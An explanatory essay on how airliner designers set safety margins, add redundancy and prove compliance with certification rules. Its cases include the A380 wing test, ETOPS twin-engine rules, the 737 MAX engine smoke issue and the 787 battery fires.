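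Airbus added strips to some of the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners inside the wing. According to a magazine report copied in the online forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*, this added 30 kg to each aircraft already built, with 16 kg in strips and 14 kg in bolts. Carrying that weight on the 12,000 km flight in the example above would take about 18 kg of fuel. For later aircraft, Airbus planned to build the extra strength into the parts themselves.

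Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, said "the static test of the wing will not be redone". The company would rely on analysis, corrected with measurements from the test. Max Kingsley-Jones reported that, according to an Airbus engineer, the European regulator had approved this approach but had not yet approved the modifications themselves. European and American regulators certified the A380 in December 2006.

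Boeing came even closer to the target load with the 777X in September 2019. *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a Seattle Times article republished by AviationPros, reports that Boeing had bent the wings up more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight. Boeing had also pressurised the cabin beyond its normal level, which the test does not usually require. At 1.48 times the limit load, or 99 per cent of the target, the skin on the underside of the fuselage buckled and split. The escaping air tore the fuselage open and blew out a passenger door.

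An FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the test barely counted as a failure. He expected Boeing to reinforce the weak area and show by analysis that the repair made up the 1 per cent shortfall. In November 2019 the FAA's spokesman said only that the agency was still discussing with Boeing how the aircraft could meet the requirements.

Regulators did not relax the strength requirement for the A380. Airbus had to reinforce the wing after it broke at 1.45 times the limit load, but the regulators were flexible about how the company could prove that the stronger wing met the rule. Airbus relied on analysis, which had a weakness, because its original analysis had wrongly predicted that the wing would pass. But the test had since given engineers measurements up to 97 per cent of the required load, so they needed the corrected analysis only for the last few per cent.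 A second test would have given better evidence, particularly that the reinforcement had not moved the weak point elsewhere, but it would have destroyed another very expensive airframe.

A wing that breaks at 1.49 times the limit load is hardly more dangerous than one that breaks at 1.51, but only the second meets the required safety factor of 1.5. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as methods for reaching decisions, not as criteria for whether a decision is right. A manufacturer can therefore treat 1.5 as binding without believing that a wing becomes dangerous just below it.

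### Calculating the chance of failure instead

The 1.5 factor applies equally to loads that engineers understand well and to loads they understand poorly. If engineers instead calculated the probability of failure, they could, in principle, put the metal where it reduces risk most. Ebner traces this idea to a German paper of 1932, which proposed basing an aircraft's strength on the expected frequency of failure, worked out from loads measured in flight.

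To make the calculation, an engineer needs to know how often loads of each size occur and how much the structure's strength varies. Zipay and colleagues simplify this by assuming that loads follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that every airframe breaks at exactly the ultimate load. The engineer must also decide how many standard deviations from the mean the limit load lies. The table shows the resulting probability that a single load breaks the aircraft.

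| Factor of safety | Limit load at 3 standard deviations | Limit load at 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1.4 | 13 in a million | 11 in a billion |
| 1.25 | 88 in a million | 290 in a billion |

Reducing the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes failure about four times as likely in the middle column and about eleven times as likely in the last one. But moving the limit load by one standard deviation changes the probability of failure at 1.5 more than 3,000-fold. Engineers would need good data on extremely rare loads to know which column applies, and real loads may not follow a bell curve. These calculations are therefore better at showing whether a change makes an aircraft safer or less safe than at giving the actual risk.

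Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, draw a similar distinction. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. They want engineers to use safety factors as well, because these remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson had used the same reasoning to defend the lifeboats on the supposedly unsinkable ship.

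A defender of probabilities could rightly reply that a fixed factor hides uncertainty without removing it, since 1.5 may be far too much for one load and too little for another. That is a good reason to calculate probabilities where the data exist, but it does not justify removing the margin where they don't. Muller and Schmid feared that a precise-looking reliability figure would give engineers unjustified confidence.

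More accurate analysis can also reduce safety without anyone changing the safety factor. A factor of 1.5 applied to a crude, cautious calculation can leave more strength than the same factor applied to an accurate one. Muller and Schmid cite a study of steel structures in which simplified calculations had called for up to 70 per cent more steel than a rigorous analysis would have, giving the structures unintended extra strength. The study raised the question of whether structures would still be safe enough once computer analysis had removed this excess, and Muller and Schmid thought the question applied equally to aircraft.

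### Choosing between designs that all pass

When several designs meet the strength rule, engineers still have to choose one. They often use a trade study, which scores each design on several criteria. Cosgrove wrote that new ideas at Boeing had to "earn their way" onto an aircraft by showing some benefit to it or its passengers.

Suppose a team is choosing between three wing panels that all meet the 1.5 requirement. Panel A is carbon fibre, B is plain aluminium, and C is aluminium with extra straps to stop cracks. The team scores each panel out of 10 for low weight, low cost and damage tolerance, which is the ability to carry loads safely with a crack until an inspector finds it. It then multiplies each score by the criterion's importance and adds up the results for each panel. In each of the last three columns, one criterion counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each.

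| Panel | Low weight | Low cost | Damage tolerance | Total if weight counts half | Total if cost counts half | Total if damage tolerance counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | **6.75** | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.75 | **6.75** | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | 5.75 | **6.75** |

Each panel ranks first under one of the weightings, even though its scores on each criterion stay the same. Equal weighting gives all three panels a score of 6, so it does not decide between them. Equal weighting also relies on the judgement that one point of damage tolerance is worth one point of cost. The team had already decided what a point means when it drew up the scales.

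The team might try to avoid weightings by comparing the panels in pairs and choosing whichever is better on more criteria. A beats B on weight and damage tolerance, and B beats C on weight and cost. But C beats A on cost and damage tolerance, so each panel loses to one of the others and none comes out best.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that this kind of difficulty is general. His theorem concerns voting, where a method has to combine individual voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that it applies fully to engineering design, with criteria in place of voters. In those terms, no method can meet all of these conditions:

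- It produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- If one design is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two designs depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, not on any third design.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

If Franssen is right, a team has no neutral procedure for turning separate rankings into the best design, so someone has to decide how much each criterion matters.

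Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, had argued the opposite, that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. There is good reason to doubt that the comparison with voting is exact, because a ballot may show only that a voter prefers A to B, whereas engineers know how many kilograms and dollars separate two panels. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use rankings alone, so it need not apply to methods that also use the sizes of the differences.

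Measuring a weight difference in kilograms does not show how much it matters compared with a difference in damage tolerance. The team still has to decide how much extra weight a given gain in damage tolerance is worth. It can often calculate the trade-off between weight and cost. If fuel costs $800 a tonne, the 300 tonnes burned to carry an extra 100 kg over the aircraft's life cost about $240,000. Ignoring interest and other savings, a panel that is 100 kg lighter is worth buying if it adds less than that to the price.

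A team can also limit how much depends on the weighting. It can discard any design that is worse than another on every criterion, and it can try a range of reasonable weightings to see whether the same design is best under all of them. In many real studies one design probably is, and the team then doesn't need a neutral weighting. Franssen's argument matters most in cases like the three panels, where the choice depends on how much damage tolerance is worth. The team can't calculate that value from fuel costs, and someone would have to put a price on the lives a stronger panel might save to express it in money.

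## Deciding how much to duplicate

Instead of making a part stronger, engineers can add redundancy by fitting a second one. Airliners have more than one hydraulic system, generator, computer and pilot. Carrying a spare pump uses as much fuel as carrying the same weight of wing panel, and the airline must also buy, inspect and repair it. Pump failures are also about twice as frequent with two pumps as with one, which causes more delays even if there are fewer accidents.

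### What a second part buys

Suppose a pump has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and the aircraft needs one working pump. If two pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The second pump makes a total loss 10,000 times less likely. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the modern form of this idea. In 1956 von Neumann was trying to build dependable computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, so that the whole could be more reliable than its parts.

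Manufacturers also rely on this multiplication to support the one-in-a-billion figures that regulators expect, because no laboratory could run a whole hydraulic system long enough to test those figures directly.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event or defect that disables several redundant parts together, such as contaminated fluid or a design mistake present in both pumps. Suppose 5 per cent of each pump's failures are of this kind. The chance of losing both pumps now has two components:

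- from a common cause: 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million
- from two separate failures: (0.95 × 1/10,000)² = about 0.009 in a million

The total is about 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times the result of the first calculation. The next table extends the example to a third pump and to a smaller common-cause share, assuming that a common cause always disables every pump.

| Pumps | All failures independent | 1 per cent common-cause | 5 per cent common-cause |
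|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |

If 5 per cent of failures have a common cause, a third pump adds weight but almost no safety. Reducing the common-cause share to 1 per cent makes the aircraft five times safer without adding pumps. An engineer who already has two pumps should therefore usually use the next kilogram of weight to keep them apart.

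It is hard to know what share of pump failures have a common cause. That share would have to be only about one in 10,000 for common causes to add no more risk than separate failures do. To confirm that, engineers would have to examine tens of thousands of failed pumps.

### Downer's objections and the engineers' replies

Downer calls redundancy indispensable, but he objects to treating multiplied failure probabilities as proof of how safe a system is. He gives several reasons why real systems are less reliable than this calculation predicts.

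Duplication makes an aircraft more complex. Each spare needs connections, sensors and controls, and these added parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it mysterious even to its designers. Engineers address this problem by tracing what happens when each part fails, although Downer says few of them would deny that this takes as much art as science. Complexity clearly has drawbacks, but the record of airliners suggests that the benefits of duplication usually outweigh them. Downer himself accepts that aircraft in service generally turn out as safe as regulators predict.

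His objection about independence is harder to answer. On 24 June 1982, British Airways flight 9, a Boeing 747, flew into a cloud of volcanic ash at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean, and all four of its engines stopped within minutes. The crew glided down out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

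In 1977 heavy rain and hail stopped both engines of a Southern Airways DC-9 over Georgia, and it crashed. Downer therefore goes too far in saying nobody had imagined that an airliner could lose all its engines. Engineers already knew that weather could stop two engines together, but they had not thought of ash, and having four engines instead of two gave no protection against it.

The main way to keep redundant parts from failing together is design diversity, which means building them differently so that they have different weaknesses. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software, and both shut down almost together because the same number was too large for it to handle. Manufacturers can have separate teams develop the redundant parts or require different programming languages. They can also use different physical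 inputs, as when an aircraft measures its height by air pressure, radar and satellite.

Experiments that Downer cites found that differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would be. Teams with similar training tend to make similar choices, and all their designs face the same weather and birds. A 20-pound swan will damage any engine designed to withstand 4-pound birds. Using different designs also costs money, because the manufacturer must develop and test two designs and the airline must stock parts for both.

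Parts that share no wiring or pipes can still fail together if people make the same mistake on each. Mechanics once left the same oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011, and all three failed in flight. As a cheap remedy, airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

Damage from a failed part can also spread to unrelated parts. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, burst. The two wing engines still gave enough thrust, but fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and engineers had considered a triple failure impossible. The crew steered by varying the power of the remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 112 of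 the 296 people on board died.

A fourth hydraulic system would not have helped if its lines had run through the same part of the tail. The manufacturer instead added a device to one of the three systems to retain some fluid if the lines there broke. Engineers call this approach isolation. They separate parts or shield them from one another, for example by putting engines in casings meant to contain broken fan blades.

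Isolation requires judgement too, because no aircraft is big enough to keep everything far from everything else. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring, but the Europeans read "segregation" more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the project. FAA staff later disagreed over how well Boeing had to protect the 737 MAX's rudder cable from engine fragments.

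Redundancy also requires a mechanism to detect a failure and switch to the spare, and that mechanism can fail too. A system that relies on one sensor, as a flight-control function on the 737 MAX did with a single angle-of-attack sensor, has no second reading to compare. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell from the readings alone which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take a majority vote, but then the voting mechanism has to work. Duplicating that mechanism only creates a need for another to choose between the two copies. A 1993 report to the FAA, which Downer quotes, said of some of these mechanisms that "they just have to work correctly".

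Engineers try to make the manager simpler than the parts it controls, or they give its job to the pilot. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. The crew shut down the right engine, which was working, and so lost the use of a good spare. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 people died. Downer cites a suggestion that somebody had miswired the warning system, but the official investigation blamed the crew's misreading of the situation.

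Downer's objections count much more against the reliability calculation than against duplicating systems. His cases show that engineers can't trust a figure just because they obtained it by multiplying, but none shows that the aircraft would have been safer with one hydraulic system or one engine. Downer thinks regulators know the arithmetic is unreliable. He says they rely more on long experience with similar aircraft, and they keep new designs close to old ones. He fears that the demand for numbers pushes designers towards redundancy even where it adds risk, and the choice of how many engines to fit is a good test of that concern.

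### Two engines or four

More engines mean more engine failures. If each engine fails once in 100,000 hours, a twin-engine aircraft will have a failure on about one 10-hour flight in 5,000, and a four-engine aircraft on about one in 2,500. The chance that an engine bursts also doubles. But the twin loses half its thrust when an engine fails, while the four-engine aircraft loses a quarter.

That difference affects the size of the engines. An airliner must be able to continue its take-off after one engine fails. In a twin, the remaining engine must supply all the thrust needed, so the two together provide about 200 per cent of it. In a four-engine aircraft, any three engines must supply that thrust, so the four together provide about 133 per cent. Twins therefore carry more spare thrust, but they are usually cheaper to run because two large engines burn less fuel and need less maintenance than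 four small ones.

Downer uses deliberately extreme numbers to show that the twin can also be safer. Each engine has a 1-in-10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The failures are independent, and either aircraft can fly on one engine. His assumptions give these results:

| Cause of loss | Two engines | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| An engine explodes | 1.99% | 3.94% |
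| All engines fail without an explosion | 0.81% | 0.01% |
| Either | 2.80% | 3.95% |

The four-engine aircraft almost eliminates the danger of losing all thrust, but it nearly doubles the danger of an explosion, which was already the larger of the two.

More generally, let p be the chance that a given engine fails during a flight and e the share of failures that destroy the aircraft. When both are small, the twin's risk is about 2pe + p². The four-engine aircraft's risk is about 4pe, because p⁴ is too small to matter. The twin is safer if p² is less than 2pe, that is, if p is less than 2e. If a given engine fails on one flight in 10,000, the twin is safer as long as more than one failure in 20,000 destroys the aircraft.

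As engines become more reliable, p falls, and a smaller e is enough to favour the twin. The formula exaggerates the twin's disadvantage because it counts two failures many hours apart on the same flight, whereas a crew that loses one engine lands as soon as it can. But it also leaves out failures with a common cause and treats a burst as equally dangerous on either aircraft, although a twin's larger engines may throw heavier fragments.

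Downer reports that Boeing came to the same conclusion about its twin-engine 777, using very different probabilities. Boeing wanted to sell the aircraft, so its conclusion deserves some suspicion, but the arithmetic depends only on p, e and the chance of a common cause. Airlines have since gathered a great deal of evidence about p.

### How twins came to cross oceans

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The limit dated from the time of piston engines, which failed far more often than jets. It forced twins to take long detours over the Atlantic and ruled them out of much of the Pacific. In the early 1980s Boeing asked for a longer limit. According to a story often told in the industry, the head of the FAA, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be a cold day in hell before he let twins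 fly long routes over water.

The FAA changed its position within a few years. In 1985 it allowed Trans World Airlines to fly Boeing 767s up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes. These permissions became known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations. Early twins needed a good service record to qualify, but the 777 already had approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, based on extra testing. In 2014 the European regulator approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes, more than six hours on one engine.

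Regulators allowed longer diversions only for aircraft with lower rates of engine shutdown. If r is the number of shutdowns per engine hour and t is the length of the diversion in hours, the chance of losing both engines independently is about 2r²t per flight hour. Either engine may fail first, at a combined rate of 2r, and the chance that the other then fails before the aircraft lands is rt.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
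|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 10 in a billion |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 2.4 in a billion |
| 5.5 hours | 0.01 | 1.1 in a billion |

The last column overstates the risk because it assumes that the first engine always fails at the point furthest from an airport. Even so, the figures for the longer diversions are on the order of one in a billion, the usual limit for catastrophic failure conditions. Regulators required more reliable engines for longer routes rather than relaxing the target.

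Manufacturers then did much better than the rules required. The Rolls-Royce Trent XWB, which powers the A350, had its first in-flight shutdown in September 2018, after the fleet had accumulated 2.2 million hours. At the strictest rate in the table, one would expect 22 shutdowns in that time. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but if it is about one per 2.2 million hours, the chance of losing both engines independently during a 5.5-hour diversion falls to roughly two in a trillion per flight hour.

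That number is a poor guide to the real chance of losing both engines, because at such low failure rates nearly all double failures have a common cause. In 2001 a fuel leak near the right engine of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic drained the tanks, and both engines stopped. The crew glided to the Azores. In 2008 ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines on a British Airways 777 as it approached Heathrow, and in 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 over New York. Everyone survived all three events. Two more engines of the same design might well have failed too, because they would have drawn on the same fuel or flown through the same birds.

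ETOPS rules therefore cover more than engine reliability. For example, the cargo hold's fire suppression system must last long enough for the aircraft to reach an airport, which matters just as much with four engines. In 2007 the FAA extended parts of the rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on the most remote routes. By then twins were crossing the oceans every day. Airbus delivered its last four-engine A380 in 2021 and Boeing its last 747 in 2023, mainly because airlines preferred twins, which cost less to run.

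### A safety device that lets in smoke

A bird can damage even a reliable engine. If it breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the engine hard enough to damage the wing. Designers can make the surrounding structure strong enough to withstand the shaking, which adds weight, or they can reduce how much of it the fan transmits. CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran, took the second approach with the LEAP-1B, the engine of the Boeing 737 MAX. When the vibration becomes severe, a load reduction device automatically disconnects the fan from the rest of the engine.

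The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on a Southwest Airlines flight describes a side effect of the device. When the device activates, oil enters the engine's compressor upstream of the ports that supply air to the cabin and cockpit. Smoke from the hot oil can then reach the people on board until a shutoff valve blocks that air. The valve closes when the engine's core slows below 62 per cent of its rated speed, or when a pilot cuts off the engine or pulls its fire switch.

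In 2023, smoke or vapour entered two Southwest aircraft after they hit birds soon after take-off. Air from the right engine normally goes to the cabin, and air from the left engine goes mostly to the cockpit. In March, birds struck the right engine of an aircraft leaving Havana, and the cabin filled with vapour. In December, a bird struck the left engine of an aircraft leaving New Orleans, and the pilots estimated that smoke filled the cockpit within five seconds. The captain could see nothing beyond the first officer and thought he might have to fly by the head-up display in front of his eyes. The smoke began to clear quickly once the first officer pulled the fire switch, and they landed with nobody hurt.

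In June 2025 the NTSB issued five recommendations, set out in the NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*:

- The FAA should ensure that airlines tell 737 MAX pilots about the danger and what to do. The NTSB marked this one urgent.
- Boeing should complete a software change that would prevent the smoke or limit it.
- CFM should work with Boeing on the same change.
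- American and European regulators should make the change compulsory once it is ready.
- American, European and Chinese regulators should find out whether related engines have the same problem. Those engines, as Flight International noted, power the Airbus A320neo family and the Chinese Comac C919.

The software would detect that the device had activated and close the valve automatically, so pilots who may be unable to see their switches would not have to. It could mistakenly close the valve on a healthy engine, but the aircraft would normally still have air from the other one. If it failed to close the valve when it should, the pilots could still do so, as they do now.

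Regulators disagreed more about what to do in the meantime. One FAA team wanted every 737 MAX operator to change its take-off procedures until the software was ready. Another argued that the change would increase pilots' workload and create new dangers. The second team had the final say, and in November 2024 the FAA announced it would require no immediate action, as Business Standard's *FAA will not require urgent 737 MAX engine action after bird strikes* reported. Sean Broderick's *Regulators Are Confident Pilots Can Manage Engine Safety Device Risks* reported that European regulators agreed that existing procedures were enough for now.

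Either team could have been right. Smoke from the device might cause one crash in 200 million take-offs, for example. A new procedure that prevented all of those crashes would still do more harm than good if mistakes in following it caused crashes more often than that. Pilots would have to follow the procedure on every flight, whereas the device had activated only twice. Nobody could measure either crash rate directly, so the decision depended on engineers' and pilots' estimates.

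The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, an audit of the decision published in April 2026, found that the FAA had followed its procedures. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the audit also found that the review board had left some of the FAA's own accident investigators' concerns unanswered. Those investigators thought that the risk assessment relied too much on human judgement and might not be cautious enough. The first complaint would apply to almost any assessment of such a rare event. The second is more serious, because when data are scarce, a cautious assumption is the main protection against a wrong estimate.

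The decision depends heavily on how bad the smoke could be. Boeing told the FAA in January 2024 that the New Orleans event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then reversed itself three days later. That flight was in daylight and clear weather, with an experienced captain who also tested other pilots. He told investigators that the same event at night or in bad weather would have been extremely challenging. In May 2026 the NTSB warned in *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* that smoke could have catastrophic results if it blocked the pilots' view during take-off. Smoke can also mislead pilots. The Kegworth crew shut down the wrong engine partly because of where they thought the smoke was coming from.

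In trusting existing procedures, the regulators also assumed that pilots could carry them out. The NTSB found that US rules did not require airlines to give pilots a simulated smoke event. When instructors included one, they only announced that the cockpit was filling with smoke. The NTSB recommended realistic training, for instance with lenses inside the oxygen mask that reduce what the pilot can see. This would take simulator time but add no weight to the aircraft and no steps to an ordinary take-off, so the objection to the interim procedures does not apply.

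Broderick's *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* reported that Boeing and CFM expected to finish the software in 2026 and that the FAA planned to make it compulsory. The inspector general expected airlines to have it on all the affected aircraft by mid-2028, more than four years after the New Orleans flight. US airlines were flying 612 aircraft with the engine in May 2025, and Boeing was building more. As of January 2026, nobody had reported a third activation.

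## Showing that a design meets the rules

Manufacturers have to rely on estimates for every catastrophic failure condition, just as the FAA did for smoke from the LEAP-1B. Engineers can show compliance with some rules directly, such as by bending a wing to its ultimate load, but they can't directly demonstrate that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. Whoever decides whether the design complies has to judge whether the argument for compliance is good enough.

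### How long a direct test would take

Suppose a system fails on average λ times per hour. If that rate is constant, the chance of running the system for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ need a test that a system failing at that rate would survive only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ = 3.0 ÷ λ

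For a rate of one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours. One system would have to run continuously for about 340,000 years without failing. If it failed once, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total to reach the same confidence.

Accumulating one billion hours would take 114,000 years, according to Downer (2017) in *The Aviation Paradox*. A test that long would still be weak, because a system that fails on average once in a billion hours would pass it 37 per cent of the time.

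Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but 1,000 copies would still need 340 years. By the same formula, after 5,000 hours of test flying without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure occurs less than once in about 1,700 hours. Even the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier, which flew 75 million hours in its whole working life, could show only that a condition occurs less than once in 25 million hours.

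### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers therefore test parts that fail often enough to measure, and combine the results by calculation. A common method is the fault tree. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as the loss of all electrical power, works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and gives each failure a probability. Some of these probabilities come from laboratory tests and some from the service record of similar parts. Others are assumptions, for instance about how quickly a pilot will react.

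Somebody has to judge, for each number, whether the test, the record or the assumption is close enough to the conditions the aircraft will meet in service. Downer calls this the problem of relevance. He cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that engineers testing American ballistic missiles privately doubted how much the tests showed about performance in a real attack.

The problem grows as the target becomes stricter. Suppose an analysis gives a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysts made a mistake and the true rate is one in 100,000. The best overall estimate is then:

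(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (0.001 × 1 in 100,000) = about 11 in a billion

The possibility of a mistake in the analysis adds ten times as much risk as the failures the analysis covers. If the target had been one in 10,000, the same doubt would have made almost no difference.

Written procedures help analysts avoid mistakes, but they can't supply the knowledge of what might go wrong. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, mentions an airliner whose four generator control units sat close together under a galley. The sink overflowed and ruined them all. A fault tree includes that event only if somebody thinks of it, and people who have spent their careers studying accidents are more likely to. McCormick, a retired certification specialist, and his NASA co-authors conclude that following the industry's safety standards is not enough by itself, and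 warn that analysts may lack the necessary expertise when a technology is new.

### The aviation paradox

Most airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted, which is surprising if tests and models are so limited. Downer's explanation is that regulators really get their confidence from how earlier aircraft performed, not from the calculations. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and expect the new type to perform about as well.

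This works only if designs change slowly. Downer points out that manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large weight savings. Slow change also lets engineers keep using what they learn from accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the cracks to the corners of the cabin windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Rounded windows have been standard since, and the lesson still applies because airliners are still pressurised metal or composite tubes.

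One difficulty for Downer is that service experience has the same problem as testing, because no single aircraft type has flown long enough to show that each of its catastrophic conditions is rarer than one in a billion. But experience can test the combined risk. British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from a total allowance of one system-caused catastrophe in 10 million hours, and 30 million hours without such an accident are enough to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies that much in ten years. The record can therefore confirm that an aircraft is about as safe as regulators expected without confirming any of the separate calculations, which fits Downer's account well.

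Downer's main test case is Concorde, which departed from the usual practice of changing designs gradually. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should not have approved it.

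Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, so with 95 per cent confidence its true rate could lie anywhere between one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, put the recent worldwide average at one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights is about 2 per cent, so Concorde was probably more dangerous than a modern airliner. But ordinary airliners also crashed more often during most of Concorde's career than they have recently, and one unusual aircraft can't establish a general rule.

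The record also does not show how much of the credit belongs to slow change, because the aircraft that changed slowly also went through years of analysis. In a later article, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called analysis and oversight vital but said they are not enough to deliver the reliability that airliners need. He also noted that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but can never perfectly define a light modification. Judging how similar a new design is to an old one is therefore itself a safety decision. Two Boeing programmes show what can go wrong, one with a new kind of battery and the other with a small change to an old aircraft.

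### The 787 battery

The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, was the first airliner to use lithium-ion batteries extensively. They weigh less than older batteries that store the same energy, so the aircraft burns less fuel. But a lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, where it produces heat faster than the heat can escape, and may then release hot gas or catch fire. The FAA had no rules for such batteries on airliners, so it wrote special conditions with nine requirements. According to Wings' *FAA relied too much on Boeing for 787 safety tests*, one required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

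Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the electrical conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to develop and make the batteries. Each aircraft had two batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent, or release gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. The news site Quartz reported a separate estimate that the chance of a battery fire was less than one in a billion.

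The venting estimate came from service history. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer on the 787, told a hearing in 2013 that GS Yuasa had experience with more than 14,000 similar cells and that none had vented, according to a New York Times report quoted by Sustainable Skies. That could have been enough data. Supporting the estimate with 95 per cent confidence takes 30 million flight hours, or 480 million cell-hours at 16 cells per aircraft, which 14,000 cells running continuously would reach in about four years. But the cells were only similar, and a good record in other equipment may not show how eight cells will behave in a box on an airliner.

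Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not set off the others. In one test, engineers drove a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. As Air Cargo Next reported, Boeing's tests showed no fire and no spread of heat from cell to cell. But investigators later found several differences between the tests and the real aircraft:

- The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) found that GS Yuasa had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions possible in service, and that the test battery differed from the final design.
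- The Japan Transport Safety Board (2014) found that engineers had carried out a short-circuit test without the wire that connects the battery box to the aircraft's electrical ground. The battery did not go into thermal runaway, and Boeing used that result to leave the hazard out of its safety assessment.
- The fault tree that Boeing gave the Japanese investigators did not cover heat spreading between cells.

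The FAA accepted the case for the battery and certified the aircraft. On 7 January 2013, one cell in a battery on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston short-circuited, and thermal runaway spread to the other seven. A mechanic found heavy smoke and two flames. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 vented in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. By then, the whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

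Two events in 52,000 hours is one in 26,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but they were enough to reject the prediction, because if it had been correct, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. After a third event in January 2014, the Japan Transport Safety Board counted three in less than 250,000 hours, about 120 times the predicted rate.

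When NTSB investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory, they saw welding that produced debris and inspections that could not reliably find debris or wrinkles inside the cells. Either defect can cause a short circuit. A good record from earlier cells is of limited use if the factory can't ensure that later ones are free of these defects.

One FAA engineer had apparently seen the danger before certification. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, former FAA engineer Michael Collins said that a colleague had warned FAA managers of a possible "catastrophic failure due to uncontrolled fire" because the battery had no fireproof enclosure. The colleague proposed a steel box vented outside the aircraft. The FAA did not require one until April 2013, after it had grounded the fleet.

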